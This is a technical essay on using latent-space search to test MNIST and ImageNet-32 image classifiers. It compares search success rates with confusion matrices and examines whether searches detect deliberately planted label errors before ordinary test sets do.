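### Why the success rate might follow the error rate

In the workshop paper, Kang and colleagues hypothesised that the success rate of a search correlates with the risk that the classifier makes the corresponding mistake. A one-dimensional model shows how this could work. Suppose the inputs of the source class follow a normal distribution around a class centre, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the boundary with the target class lies $d$ from the centre. The classifier assigns every input beyond the boundary to the target class, so the error rate is $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

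Now suppose a search can move any input up to a distance $r$ toward the boundary. Call $r$ its reach. The search succeeds from every seed that starts beyond $d-r$, so its success rate is $\Phi((r-d)/\sigma)$. With a reach of $3\sigma$, the two rates are:

| Distance to the boundary | Error rate | Expected errors in 1,000 test images | Search success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5\sigma$ | 6.7% | 67 | 93% |
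| $2.5\sigma$ | 0.6% | 6 | 69% |
| $3.5\sigma$ | 0.02% | 0.2 | 31% |
| $4.5\sigma$ | 0.0003% | 0.003 | 7% |

The pairs at $3.5\sigma$ and $4.5\sigma$ would probably both have an empty cell in the confusion matrix, with a chance of 79% for the closer pair and over 99% for the other. Yet 1,000 searches would succeed about 310 times for the closer pair and 67 times for the other, a difference far too large to be luck. A confusion appears in the matrix only if the test set includes an input from the thin tail of the distribution, while a search can use seeds from near the middle. If the model is roughly right, a search can therefore rank pairs even when their cells in the confusion matrix are all empty.

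If $q$ is the error rate, the success rate is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) + r/\sigma)$. In principle, a tester could use this formula to estimate the error rate from the success rate, but the estimate would be very sensitive to the reach $r$. A success rate of 31% implies an error rate of 0.02% if the reach is $3\sigma$, but 0.13%, about six times as high, if it is $2.5\sigma$.

Ranking pairs requires $r/\sigma$ to be the same for every pair, though its value can be unknown. This condition could fail if people write some digits more variably than others. Suppose a search has a reach of 3, one class has $\sigma=1$ and a boundary at 2.5, and a more variable class has $\sigma=2$ and a boundary at 4.5. The more variable class has twice the error rate (1.2% against 0.6%) but a lower success rate (23% against 69%), so the search would rank the two pairs in the wrong order.

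The model leaves out much else. A class may have several separate styles, such as 4s with open and closed tops, and then its distribution has more than one centre. A third class may lie between the source and the target. The generative model may be unable to generate some of the inputs that the classifier would misclassify. The model also assumes that a 4 is still a 4 after the search has moved it, which becomes doubtful when the reach is larger than the natural variation of the class.

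### Are real boundaries simple enough?

In more than one dimension, the model amounts to a flat boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested how well this describes real networks. If the boundary is flat, the error rate $\mu$ on noisy copies of an image fixes the distance from the image to its nearest error:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

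where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of an image. They then used an attack that follows the network's gradients to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the formula's prediction.

In one of their examples, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest image classified as a poodle would be at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, so the formula gave a fair estimate. But an untargeted attack found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur.

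These experiments added noise to individual images, whereas a targeted error rate depends on how natural images of a class differ from each other. So the experiments support the assumption of a flat boundary better than they support the link between search success and test errors.

The formula also gives the distance a random search can reach with a given number of candidates. SINVAD's starting noise moves each candidate about 20 from the seed, but nearly all of this movement is parallel to any given flat boundary, so a candidate has only a 1% chance of crossing a boundary 2.3 away. For an even chance that at least one candidate crosses, the boundary must be within about 2.5 of the seed with 100 candidates, 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.8 with 10,000. Using ten times as many candidates therefore extends the reach by only 0.6 or 0.7. A search that can find the right direction needs far fewer candidates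 than a random search.

Ford and colleagues also describe an exception on MNIST. A network trained to resist small adversarial changes did resist them, but in random noise it classified only 78% of digits correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round pixels to black or white, which produces a boundary that is not at all flat. On such a network, a search limited to small changes could make errors seem rare when they are common in noise.

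The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality helps bound the success rate when the boundary is curved. It states that among all regions containing the same share of a normal distribution, a region with a flat boundary has the fewest points within any given distance of the region. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applies this theorem to images generated from normally distributed latent codes, which is roughly the kind of space SINVAD searches. If the codes of the source class are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, an exhaustive search of reach $r$ must have a success rate of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q)+r/\sigma)$, whatever the boundary's shape.

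If a search is exhaustive, its failures are more informative than its successes. A low success rate would prove that the error rate is low. A high success rate is much weaker evidence that the error rate is high, because the target region could consist of slivers that pass close to most seeds but contain almost no natural inputs.

SINVAD's search is far from exhaustive. By the same theorem, if the classifier assigns a tenth of all normally distributed codes to each digit, then at least $\Phi(-1.28+4)$, or 99.67%, of all codes are within a distance of 4 of a code that it classifies as "9". Even if all the exceptions were 4s, they would make up only 3.3% of the 4s. So for every class pair, at least 96% of the seeds are within a distance of 4 of an image that the classifier assigns to the target class. An exhaustive search within that distance would have a success rate near 100% for every pair,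 so it could hardly rank them.

SINVAD's success rates on MNIST range from 17% to 99%. Most of the failures probably occurred because the search missed a nearby target, not because there was none, although SINVAD's codes are only approximately normal and the classifier may not divide them equally. The success rate can still be useful, because the target class may well fill a larger share of the nearby space when the two classes look alike. But it is a poor measure of the distance to the nearest error.

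### Combining several budgets

Papernot and colleagues chose their limit of 14.5% because allowing more changes barely increased the success rate, which was already 97.1% across all pairs. That is a sensible way to show how powerful an attack is, but it leaves little room for pairs to differ. To compare pairs, they therefore repeated the attack with nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and combined the results into a measure they call hardness:

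$$H(s,t) = \int \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\,d\tau \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (\tau_{k+1}-\tau_k)\,\frac{\varepsilon_{k+1}+\varepsilon_k}{2}.$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the success rate under the $k$-th limit, $\varepsilon_k$ is the average share of pixels altered, and $K$ is the number of limits. The sum is the area under a curve of average change against success rate. In this invented example, both pairs reach 100% under the loosest limit:

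| Limit on pixels altered | Easier pair: success rate, average change | Harder pair: success rate, average change |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40%, 1% | 10%, 1% |
| 5% | 80%, 2% | 50%, 3% |
| 15% | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% |

For the easier pair, $H = 0.4 \times 1.5\% + 0.2 \times 2.5\% = 1.1\%$. For the harder one, $H = 0.4 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 4.5\% = 3.05\%$. The success rates under the 15% limit alone would not distinguish the two pairs.

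The measure is flawed when success rates stay well below 100%, because the integral stops at the highest success rate reached and so leaves out the searches that failed. A third pair might need the same average changes as the harder pair but succeed only a fifth as often under every limit. Its success rates would be 2%, 10% and 20%, and its hardness would be only 0.61%, making it look like the easiest of the three. This flaw probably mattered little for Papernot and colleagues, whose attack nearly always succeeded, but it would seriously distort a comparison based on SINVAD's success rates.

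A simple fix is to count every failed search as having used the whole limit, then average over all attempts. With a limit of 15%, the three pairs score 3%, 6% and 13.2%, which puts them in the right order.

SINVAD could provide a similar average without running the classifier any further. When a search succeeds, its final fitness score is the distance between the result and the seed. If the tester records this score for each of the 1,000 attempts, the share of scores below any chosen distance is the success rate under that limit. These distances are upper bounds, since the search may have missed a closer image.

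## What do the two matrices show side by side?

Kang and colleagues printed their confusion matrix next to a table of search successes for the same MNIST classifier, a network with six hidden layers that they trained on 60,000 digits. They report that the differences between pairs are "more pronounced" in the search table, but they don't calculate how closely the two tables agree. Every average, correlation and adjusted figure below is a new calculation from their printed counts.

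The table below combines the two matrices. Each cell gives the number of successful searches out of 1,000, followed by the number of test errors in brackets if there were any.

| Source | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | to 6 | to 7 | to 8 | to 9 | Average successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 182 | 788 | 805 | 578 | 879 | 861 (1) | 785 (1) | 672 | 745 | 699 |
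| 1 | 172 | – | 893 | 925 (3) | 607 | 514 | 685 (1) | 825 | 776 (1) | 557 | 662 |
| 2 | 541 (2) | 667 (1) | – | 947 (1) | 451 (1) | 405 | 620 | 671 (2) | 602 | 436 | 593 |
| 3 | 501 | 660 | 755 (1) | – | 337 | 872 (2) | 365 | 630 | 563 | 491 | 575 |
| 4 | 492 | 585 | 797 (1) | 674 | – | 667 | 697 (2) | 921 | 664 (1) | 940 (7) | 715 |
| 5 | 696 (1) | 463 | 484 | 974 (4) | 474 | – | 714 (2) | 594 (1) | 764 | 668 (1) | 648 |
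| 6 | 803 (2) | 700 (1) | 843 (1) | 615 | 843 (2) | 803 (2) | – | 375 | 695 | 647 | 703 |
| 7 | 471 | 607 (3) | 705 (4) | 915 (1) | 605 | 508 | 166 | – | 424 | 847 (1) | 583 |
| 8 | 500 (1) | 634 | 922 (1) | 987 (3) | 656 | 881 | 663 (1) | 712 | – | 831 (1) | 754 |
| 9 | 525 | 543 | 518 | 937 (4) | 975 (6) | 647 (4) | 585 | 980 (2) | 768 (4) | – | 720 |
| Average successes | 522 | 560 | 745 | 864 | 614 | 686 | 595 | 721 | 659 | 685 | 665 |

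As Kang and colleagues expected, class 3 to class 4 is a difficult pair. Searches in that direction succeeded only 337 times, half as often as searches from 4 to 3.

### How far the two tables agree

The pairs with more test errors tend to have more successful searches:

| Test errors | Class pairs | Average successes | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 578 | 166 | 921 |
| 1 | 21 | 741 | 451 | 947 |
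| 2 | 9 | 769 | 541 | 980 |
| 3 or 4 | 8 | 819 | 607 | 987 |
| 6 or 7 | 2 | 958 | 940 | 975 |

The 40 pairs with at least one test error average 774 successes, and the 50 pairs with none average 578. The two matrices agree most clearly at the extremes, where the nine pairs with the most successes all have at least one test error and the nine with the fewest have none. The two pairs that the classifier confused most, 4 to 9 and 9 to 4, have 940 and 975 successes.

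The pattern also holds within each row and each column, so it isn't fully explained by a few badly written digits that might have both more errors and more successful searches, whatever the target. For each of the ten source digits, searches succeeded more often on average toward the targets with errors than toward those without. Likewise, for each of the ten target digits, searches succeeded more often on average from the sources with errors than from those without. For example, the classifier misread six digits as 3, and searches from those six toward 3 succeeded between 915 and 987 times. It never misread a 0, 4 or 6 as a 3, and searches from those toward 3 succeeded 805, 674 and 615 times.

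In the middle of the range, the two groups overlap a lot. If you pick one pair with errors and one without at random, the pair with errors has more successes about 82% of the time. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, is 0.56 for the 90 pairs. The highest value possible here is 0.90, because 50 pairs are tied at zero errors.

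### Pairs on which they disagree

Four pairs have no test errors but more than 850 successful searches: 4 to 7 (921), 1 to 2 (893), 8 to 5 (881) and 0 to 5 (879). Searches from 7 to 2 succeeded only 705 times, although the classifier misread four 7s as 2s.

This is only weak evidence of a contradiction. By the rule of three, the true error rate for 4 to 7 could be as high as 0.3%, close to the 0.4% observed for 7 to 2. If the two pairs had the same true rate, all four errors would fall among the 7s about 7% of the time. With 90 pairs to choose from, a few comparisons this odd are easy to find.

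Sixteen pairs have more than 850 successes, and together they have 35 test errors, or about 2.2 each. If all sixteen had the same true error rate, we would expect about two of their cells to be empty by chance, but four are empty. So the classifier does misread perhaps half of the four surprising pairs now and then, but we can't tell which ones from the test set.

The comparison between 4 to 7 and 4 to 9 is a better candidate for a real disagreement. Both start from the same 982 images, and the classifier misread seven of them as 9s and none as 7s. If the two errors were equally likely, a split this lopsided in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time. But the searches succeeded about equally often for the two pairs, 921 and 940 times, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Both success rates are close to 100%, so a smaller search budget might have separated the pairs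 better.

Some pairs show the opposite pattern. The classifier misread four 9s as 5s, making 9 to 5 one of the ten most frequent confusions, but the search succeeded 647 times for this pair, which is below the overall average. This is possibly because a few 9s look very much like 5s while most look very different. Those few would appear in the confusion matrix but have little effect on the search success rate. The printed totals don't show whether this happened because they don't record which seeds succeeded.

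### Which direction is easier?

For many pairs of digits, searches succeed much more often in one direction than in the other. From 9 to 3 they succeeded 937 times, and from 3 to 9 only 491 times. The gap between the two directions averages 166 successes across the 45 pairs. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 44, and 36 of the 45 gaps are larger than that.

The confusion matrix doesn't confirm these differences. The two directions have different error counts in 23 of the 45 pairings, and the direction with more errors also has more successful searches in 13 of those 23, about what we would expect by chance. In five of the 13, errors and successful searches are both more common toward 3. Without the pairings that include a 3, the two matrices agree in 8 of 18. One of the clearest disagreements is between 1 and 7. The classifier misread three 7s as 1s and no 1s as 7s, but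 searches succeeded 825 times from 1 to 7 and 607 times from 7 to 1.

Most of the 23 differences in error counts are only one or two images, so they would be a poor guide to direction even if the searches were perfect. The overall agreement between the tables comes from which digits look alike. If we add up the two directions of each pairing, the rank correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.69. In reading research, *Modelling normal and impaired letter recognition* similarly averaged the two directions of every letter pair before comparing a computer model's confusions with people's.

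Averaging is reasonable for finding which digits are hard to tell apart. It is less suitable when the two mistakes have different consequences, and on this evidence a tester shouldn't use the search table to decide which of the two is more common.

### Separating pairs from digits

A high success count can mean that two digits are easy to confuse, or just that the target is easy to reach from any digit. Searches toward 3 succeeded 864 times on average, and searches toward 0 only 522 times. Five of the ten highest counts in the table are for searches toward 3.

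To separate the two explanations, we can estimate how many successes each pair would have if only the source and the target mattered, each with its own fixed effect:

$$\text{expected}_{st} = m + a_s + b_t,$$

where $m$ is the overall average of 665, $a_s$ is the effect of source $s$ and $b_t$ is the effect of target $t$. In a complete table, $a_s$ would be the row average minus $m$, and $b_t$ the column average minus $m$. But this table has no diagonal, which distorts the averages slightly. The average for source 3, for example, is too low partly because 3 is the only digit that never gets to aim at the easy target 3. The least-squares solution corrects for this. If $R_k$ is the total of row $k$, $C_k$ the total of column $k$, and $G$ the total of the whole table, then for ten classes

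$$a_s = \frac{9R_s + C_s - G}{80}, \qquad b_t = \frac{9C_t + R_t - G}{80}.$$

The effect of starting from a 4 is +45 and the effect of aiming at a 7 is +48, so the expected count for 4 to 7 is $665+45+48=758$. The actual count was 921, which is 163 more. Here are the results for some of the pairs:

| Class pair | Test errors | Successes | Expected from source and target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
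| 9 to 4 | 6 | 975 | 676 | +299 |
| 3 to 5 | 2 | 872 | 616 | +256 |
| 6 to 0 | 2 | 803 | 554 | +249 |
| 4 to 9 | 7 | 940 | 736 | +204 |
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 879 | 703 | +176 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 893 | 722 | +171 |
| 3 to 1 | 0 | 660 | 489 | +171 |
| 4 to 7 | 0 | 921 | 758 | +163 |
| 8 to 5 | 0 | 881 | 774 | +107 |
| 7 to 2 | 4 | 705 | 661 | +44 |
| 8 to 3 | 3 | 987 | 946 | +41 |
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 805 | 875 | −70 |
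| 9 to 5 | 4 | 647 | 742 | −95 |
| 7 to 6 | 0 | 166 | 522 | −356 |

The four surprising pairs all have success counts well above what their source and target digits explain, so if the search results for them are misleading, the reason is something specific to the pair. The count of 805 for 0 to 3 looked high but is low for a search toward 3. The pair 8 to 3 has the highest count in the table but ranks near the middle once its source and target digits are taken into account. The count of 660 for 3 to 1 looked ordinary, but it is high for a source and a target that are both difficult.

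About a third of the variation in the search table comes from the separate effects of sources and targets, and two thirds is specific to pairs. The agreement with the confusion matrix is also mostly specific to pairs. Pairs with errors averaged 196 more successes than pairs without errors before adjusting for the source and target effects, and 163 more after. Of the 40 pairs with errors, 33 have more successes than those effects predict, compared with 14 of the 50 pairs without errors.

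The target effects are still worth keeping, because they may show that this classifier answers "3" too readily. It misclassified 16 test images as "3", more than as any other digit and about twice the average of 8. Over all ten targets, the rank correlation between average successes and total errors is 0.57, which is suggestive but could be luck with only ten points. The correlation is weaker for sources, at 0.34. The 9s account for 20 of the 81 errors, yet searches from 9 succeed only slightly more often than searches from 4, and less often than searches from 8.

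Another possible reason for the 3s is that the classifier assigns a large part of the latent space to "3", including many codes unlike those of any real digit. The random starting noise would then often land there, whatever the seed. A quick check would be to decode a few thousand random codes and count how the classifier labels them. Since the target effects may be partly real and partly produced by the search, a tester should look at both the raw and adjusted counts. *Shades of smiles*, a study of how people classify facial expressions, prints its full confusion matrix for a similar reason, since indices corrected for bias tend to hide where the bias came from.

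The adjustment also needs a table with most of its cells filled. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) searches a latent space for images of a chosen source class that the classifier assigns to a chosen target class. It covers 20 class pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. With ten classes, that would be only two pairs per target, too few to tell whether the classifier confuses a particular pair or the target is easy to reach from most classes.

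### Does a wider spread mean a better measure?

The claim that differences are "more pronounced" in the search table is true of the raw counts, which range from 166 to 987, while the error counts range from 0 to 7. Relative to the average, the error counts vary more. The highest error count is nearly eight times the average and more than half the cells are zero, while the highest search count is about 1.5 times the average and the lowest is a quarter of it.

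The search table clearly has more data. Its averages are based on 59,867 successes, while the confusion matrix has 81 errors. With 1,000 searches per pair, chance accounts for only around 0.5% of the variation between pairs, so if Kang and colleagues ran the same searches again, the new table would have a correlation of about 0.99 with the old one. Chance matters far more in the confusion matrix. The cells average 0.9 errors, so chance alone would give the counts a variance of about 0.9, compared with their actual variance of 1.98. Nearly half of the variation is therefore probably due to chance, and a second test set of 10,000 images would produce counts with a correlation of only about 0.55 with the first.

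The same contrast appears in studies of human perception. In *Acoustic Correlates of Auditory Object and Event Perception*, listeners rarely confused sounds from different categories, so the confusion data were much sparser than ratings of how dissimilar the sounds were. The two kinds of data gave similar results, but with important differences.

However, a repeatable measure can still measure the wrong thing. If the success of a search depended only on how much ink the target digit needs, the search table would still have a wide spread and look nearly the same every time, but it would contain very little information about the classifier's mistakes. The spread alone can't rule this out, so the evidence for the search has to be its agreement with the classifier's errors.

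For this classifier, the searches predict the test errors about as well as another 10,000 labelled digits would, without needing any new labelled images. The ordinary correlation between search successes and error counts is 0.50, close to the 0.55 expected from a second test set. Without 4 to 9 and 9 to 4, the correlations fall to 0.46 for the search and 0.40 for the second test set. This is a rough estimate because it infers the amount of noise from a single confusion matrix.

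With a test set ten times as large, the confusion matrix would contain around 800 errors instead of 81, and its ranking of the pairs would be much closer to the true one. But ten times as many searches would barely change the search table, because it has so little noise left. The table's remaining disagreements with the true error rates must come from the generative model, the search settings, or the difference between moving an image and observing natural mistakes. Repeating the experiment with a second VAE, starting from the notebooks that Kang and colleagues published, would help separate these causes.

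## Does search notice a planted confusion before the test set does?

Following a single class pair across several networks, with the same VAE and search settings, helps to isolate the classifier's effect on the success rate. Any change in the rate must then come from the classifier or from chance.

Kang and colleagues did this with networks they had deliberately trained to confuse two classes. They swapped the labels on a share $\alpha$ of the two classes' training images and trained a new network for each value of $\alpha$, up to 0.3. At $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, a tenth of the 0s carry the label "1" and a tenth of the 1s carry the label "0". They then recorded search successes and test errors for the planted pair. Wrong labels are a realistic fault to plant. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the developers of DeepCrime, a fault-planting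 tool, used forum posts, bug reports and interviews with experts as the basis for a set of faults that includes wrong labels.

In the workshop paper, Kang and colleagues had mixed only 0 with 1. The journal version adds 2 with 5 and 6 with 7, and three pairs from a ten-class version of ImageNet-32: spider with Siamese cat, jellyfish with maze, and airliner with dog. All of these are pairs that the classifier rarely confused before the mixing. The average correlations between $\alpha$ and the two signals were:

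| Images | Share of labels mixed | Search successes | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Up to 10% | 0.877 | 0.525 |
| MNIST | 20% or more | 0.977 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-32 | Up to 10% | 0.829 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet-32 | 20% or more | 0.911 | 0.930 |

When few labels were wrong, the search successes followed $\alpha$ much more closely than the test errors did, but when many were wrong, there was little difference. Kang and colleagues conclude that searches detect labelling problems more consistently when the problems are mild.

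### Why the test errors respond late

If a fraction $\alpha$ of the 0s are labeled "1" and a network can't tell which, it minimizes its training loss by scoring every 0 at about $1-\alpha$ for "0" and $\alpha$ for "1". The predicted class stays "0" while $\alpha$ is below 0.5, and *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) accordingly describes the ideal classifier's error rate as a step function of the share of wrong labels. But the lead of "0" over "1" shrinks as soon as $\alpha$ rises above zero. The ratio of the two scores falls from 99 to 1 at $\alpha = 0.01$ to 9 to 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$, so a search has a smaller gap to close.

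A rough model shows how this could produce the pattern in the correlations. Measure the lead by the logarithm of the ratio, $\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, and suppose that individual images vary around this value with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a search can reduce the lead by 2. With these invented settings, the results are:

| Share of labels mixed | Average lead | Expected errors in 1,000 test images | Search success rate |
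|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.002 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 1.6 | 17% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 14 | 42% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 83 | 73% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 198 | 88% |

At a 5% mix, the search's success rate has clearly risen, while one or two test errors are hard to distinguish from none. Between 20% and 30%, both signals rise by more than ten percentage points, and chance hardly affects either. The search's success rate is also approaching 100%, so it can't rise much further. This might explain why test errors have a slightly higher correlation on ImageNet-32 in that range, although such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

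Test errors rise much earlier if the network memorises the wrong labels instead of averaging over them. Nakkiran and Bansal labelled 30% of the cats in CIFAR-10 as objects instead of animals and trained a network until it made no errors on its training labels. It then classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, and the other animals were largely unaffected. When they varied the share of wrong labels for one class, the test error rate stayed close to that share. A network trained for less time did not reproduce the wrong labels in this way. They found the same contrast on MNIST with a simpler kind of classifier when they varied how strongly they restricted it from fitting individual examples.

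If the MNIST networks of Kang and colleagues had memorised the labels like this, a 2% mix would have produced about 20 errors among the 980 test 0s, far more than the largest count of 7 in the original confusion matrix. The correlation between $\alpha$ and the test errors would have been close to 1 from the start. A correlation of 0.525 suggests that their networks mostly averaged over the wrong labels, at least when there were few of them.

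Memorisation can also help searches. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained networks on MNIST with a share of the training labels randomised, then searched for small pixel changes that caused errors. As the share grew, the error rate under this search jumped, while the ordinary test error rose much more slowly. In a simplified task with noisy copies of one 0 and one 1, most of the errors the search found lay close to mislabelled training images. A search can move toward such an image, but a test image causes an error only if it is already close enough to one.

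Theory also gives a reason to expect this. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that, under broad conditions, any classifier that fits noisy training labels perfectly must be vulnerable to small changes in its input, even if its test error is low. But Sanyal and colleagues found far fewer successful attacks early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. Training length can therefore affect both signals, and the head start that Kang and colleagues found may not carry over to networks trained differently.

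### Finding the fault without knowing where it is

A correlation measures how closely a signal follows a straight line, not how soon a tester would notice a problem. If the test set showed no errors at mixes of 0%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, then 50 errors at 10%, the correlation would be only 0.65, even though any tester would notice the 50 errors. A success rate that rose from 20.0% to 20.5% in equal steps would have a correlation of 1, but no tester would notice the change.

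Kang and colleagues plot the search signal as the rise $s_\alpha - s_0$, where $s_\alpha$ is the success rate at mix $\alpha$ and $s_0$ is the rate without mixing, but they plot the test error rate with nothing subtracted. Subtracting $s_0$ doesn't change the correlation for a single pair, because $s_0$ is constant for that pair. The subtraction matters in practice, though, because a tester who suspects a labelling fault usually has no clean network from which to get $s_0$.

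The starting success rate matters a lot for the MNIST pairs, which Kang and colleagues chose because searches for them seldom succeeded. In their original table, searches from 0 to 1 succeeded 18% of the time. A rise of 50 percentage points, roughly the top of the range in their MNIST plot, would bring the rate to 68%, about the average for all 90 pairs. A tester who looked for the highest success rates would overlook this pair. Adjusting for the source and target digits wouldn't be enough to fix this, because 9 to 4 would still stand out more even if all 1,000 searches from 0 to 1 succeeded.

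By contrast, eight errors could put the planted pair at the top of the confusion matrix. The cells for all six ordered pairs started empty, and the highest count in any cell was 7. If the classifier misread 1.3% of 0s as 1s, the test set would have about a 95% chance of containing at least eight such errors. In the rough model above, a mix of about 10% produces that error rate. So the search could respond first if the tester is watching the right pair, but the test set could identify the pair first if the tester doesn't know which one it is.

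Kang and colleagues knew the pair in advance and report no results for the other pairs in the mixed networks, so we can't tell how often an unaffected pair would show an equally large rise. Some rises are likely even without a fault, because pairs chosen for their unusually low success rates in one network tend to have higher rates in the next. This could exaggerate the rise at the first step away from $\alpha = 0$ if $s_0$ came from the network they used to choose the pairs.

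With one network per value of $\alpha$, differences between training runs add further noise. If there were six networks per pair in the range up to 10%, and the three pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the average correlation on MNIST would run from about −0.1 to 0.8 for the test set and from about 0.6 to 0.97 for the search. The same gap appears on both image collections, which makes pure luck less likely, but its size is very uncertain. In the workshop paper, Kang and colleagues call the results "somewhat stochastic". Their published notebooks should make it fairly easy to repeat the experiment with 0 and 1 several times.

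*DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter design. It relied on DeepCrime, which by default trains 20 networks with a fault and 20 without it, and counts the fault as detected only if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant and not negligible. *DeepMetis* started with faults that the existing test sets had missed, including changed training labels, and searched for inputs that the clean networks handled correctly and the faulty ones didn't. Adding these inputs increased the test sets' ability to detect planted faults by 63% on average.

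To imitate an unknown fault, Riccio and colleagues left out one fault at a time and generated inputs using only the others. The enlarged test sets detected the omitted fault 82% of the time on average. This is better evidence than the label-mixing experiment provides that searches can reveal faults nobody was looking for. But the method measures overall performance, so it doesn't identify a confused class pair. It also needs networks with known faults to guide the search.

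The ten-class ImageNet-32 network was only 67.4% accurate, so it already made many errors before any mixing. If each class had the usual 50 test images, one extra error would change the targeted error rate by two percentage points. The low correlation of 0.454 in this comparison may therefore mostly reflect a small test set.

Kang and colleagues also compared the searches only with error counts. In a network that averages over the wrong labels, the mean score for "1" across the test 0s is roughly $\alpha$, so it would rise as soon as there were any wrong labels, and no search is needed to measure it. Comparing the searches with these scores would show whether they add any information that the classifier doesn't already provide.

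### Planted faults in traffic signs

Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, also checked a latent-space search by planting wrong labels. They use a conditional VAE, whose decoder takes a code and a class label and generates an image of that class. The search starts from a random code and takes 20 steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. Each number in the code can change by at most 0.5. The search has no target class, so any wrong answer counts as a failure.

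On German traffic signs, Speth and colleagues generated 2,000 images for each of 43 classes. The classifier got 76% of them wrong, compared with about 8% for images from random codes. The failure rate ranged from 2.6% for "No Entry" to 99.9% for "Bicycles Crossing". For two MNIST classifiers, the overall failure rates were 15% and 24%, compared with 0.2% and 0.3% for random codes.

They then trained five faulty traffic sign classifiers by mislabeling images with bright borders. The mislabeled images made up between 2% and 30% of the training images. For the class "No Passing" and the 30% fault, about 1,200 of the 2,000 images from the search had bright borders, compared with about 1,000 of 2,000 images from random codes, so the search had moved only slightly toward the fault. The images from random codes also revealed the fault. The faulty classifier scored the correct class below 20% on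 about 500 of those images, while the original classifier scored it near 100% on almost all of them.

The search was more useful for identifying what the failures had in common. Speth and colleagues grouped the failing images by their codes. For the classifier with a 10% fault, one group of 385 images had its centre 0.41 away from the average code of bright-bordered images, while the groups for the original classifier were all more than 1.09 away. Someone looking at the image at the centre of the 385 could see the bright border and guess the cause, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

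However, the ordinary test set also responded to the fault at every level:

| Share of training images with the fault | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.1% |
| 2% | 87.8% |
| 5% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% |
| 20% | 70.9% |
| 30% | 59.1% |

The drop at 2% is small enough that it might be a difference between training runs, but the drop at 10% is easy to notice. These results therefore don't show that a search detects a fault before the test set does. They also don't measure confusion between particular class pairs, because Speth and colleagues defined the fault by brightness and reported failures by source class, regardless of which wrong class the classifier predicted. Their method could cover class pairs if the loss rewarded a chosen target class and only predictions of that class counted as successes.

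### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would hide the planted pair from the tester and compare how well the two signals find it:

1. Someone else picks an ordered class pair at random and gives a share $\alpha$ of the source class's training images the target's label. Some training sets stay clean.
2. They train about 20 networks on each training set.
3. The tester, who doesn't know the pair, uses each signal to rank all 90 pairs.
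4. They count how often each signal ranks the planted pair first, and use the clean networks to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

Changing labels in only one direction would also test whether a signal can distinguish 0 to 1 from 1 to 0, which Kang and colleagues' two-way swaps can't test. The result for each signal would be the smallest $\alpha$ at which it reliably finds the pair. DeepCrime already finds such thresholds for test sets by starting with an extreme fault and running a binary search over the possible settings.

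The two signals should also have the same budget. A table with 1,000 searches for each of 90 pairs would take about 83 hours at 3.3 seconds per search, the speed Weißl and colleagues measured for SINVAD on MNIST. In that time, a person who labels one digit every ten seconds could add about 30,000 images to the test set, or 3,000 per digit. By the rule of three, 3,000 images would probably reveal an error with a rate of 0.1%. Machine time is usually cheaper than a person's time, so the comparison should count money as well as hours.

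The randomly chosen pair should sometimes be two similar digits, because people are more likely to mislabel those. Searches from 4 to 9 already succeeded 94% of the time on the original network, so wrong labels could raise that rate by at most six percentage points. The test errors for this pair could increase much more. A smaller search budget would leave more room for the success rate to rise, but the tester would have to choose that budget before knowing which pair is affected.

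Teams that retrain a classifier regularly could run this experiment with a tester who also has an earlier, clean network. Both signals would then measure changes since that network, which would help searches with pairs like 0 to 1. But success rates also vary between clean networks. If the changes from retraining had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the largest rise among 90 unaffected pairs would typically be about 12 points, as large as the rise from a 4% mix in the rough model.

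## When a search succeeds, has the classifier made a mistake?

Suppose a search starts from a 4 and ends at an image that the classifier labels "9". Whether that answer is wrong depends on what the image now looks like to people:

| What people see | Is "9" a mistake? | Place in a confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Still a 4 | Yes | The cell for 4 to 9 |
| A 9 | No | The diagonal |
| Something between a 4 and a 9 | There is no agreed answer | None |
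| No digit at all | There is no right answer | None |

Only an image that still looks like a 4 corresponds to an error in the confusion matrix for this pair. If people see a third digit, such as a 7, the classifier has still made a mistake, but for the pair 7 to 9. SINVAD's class escape rate counts all of these images as successes.

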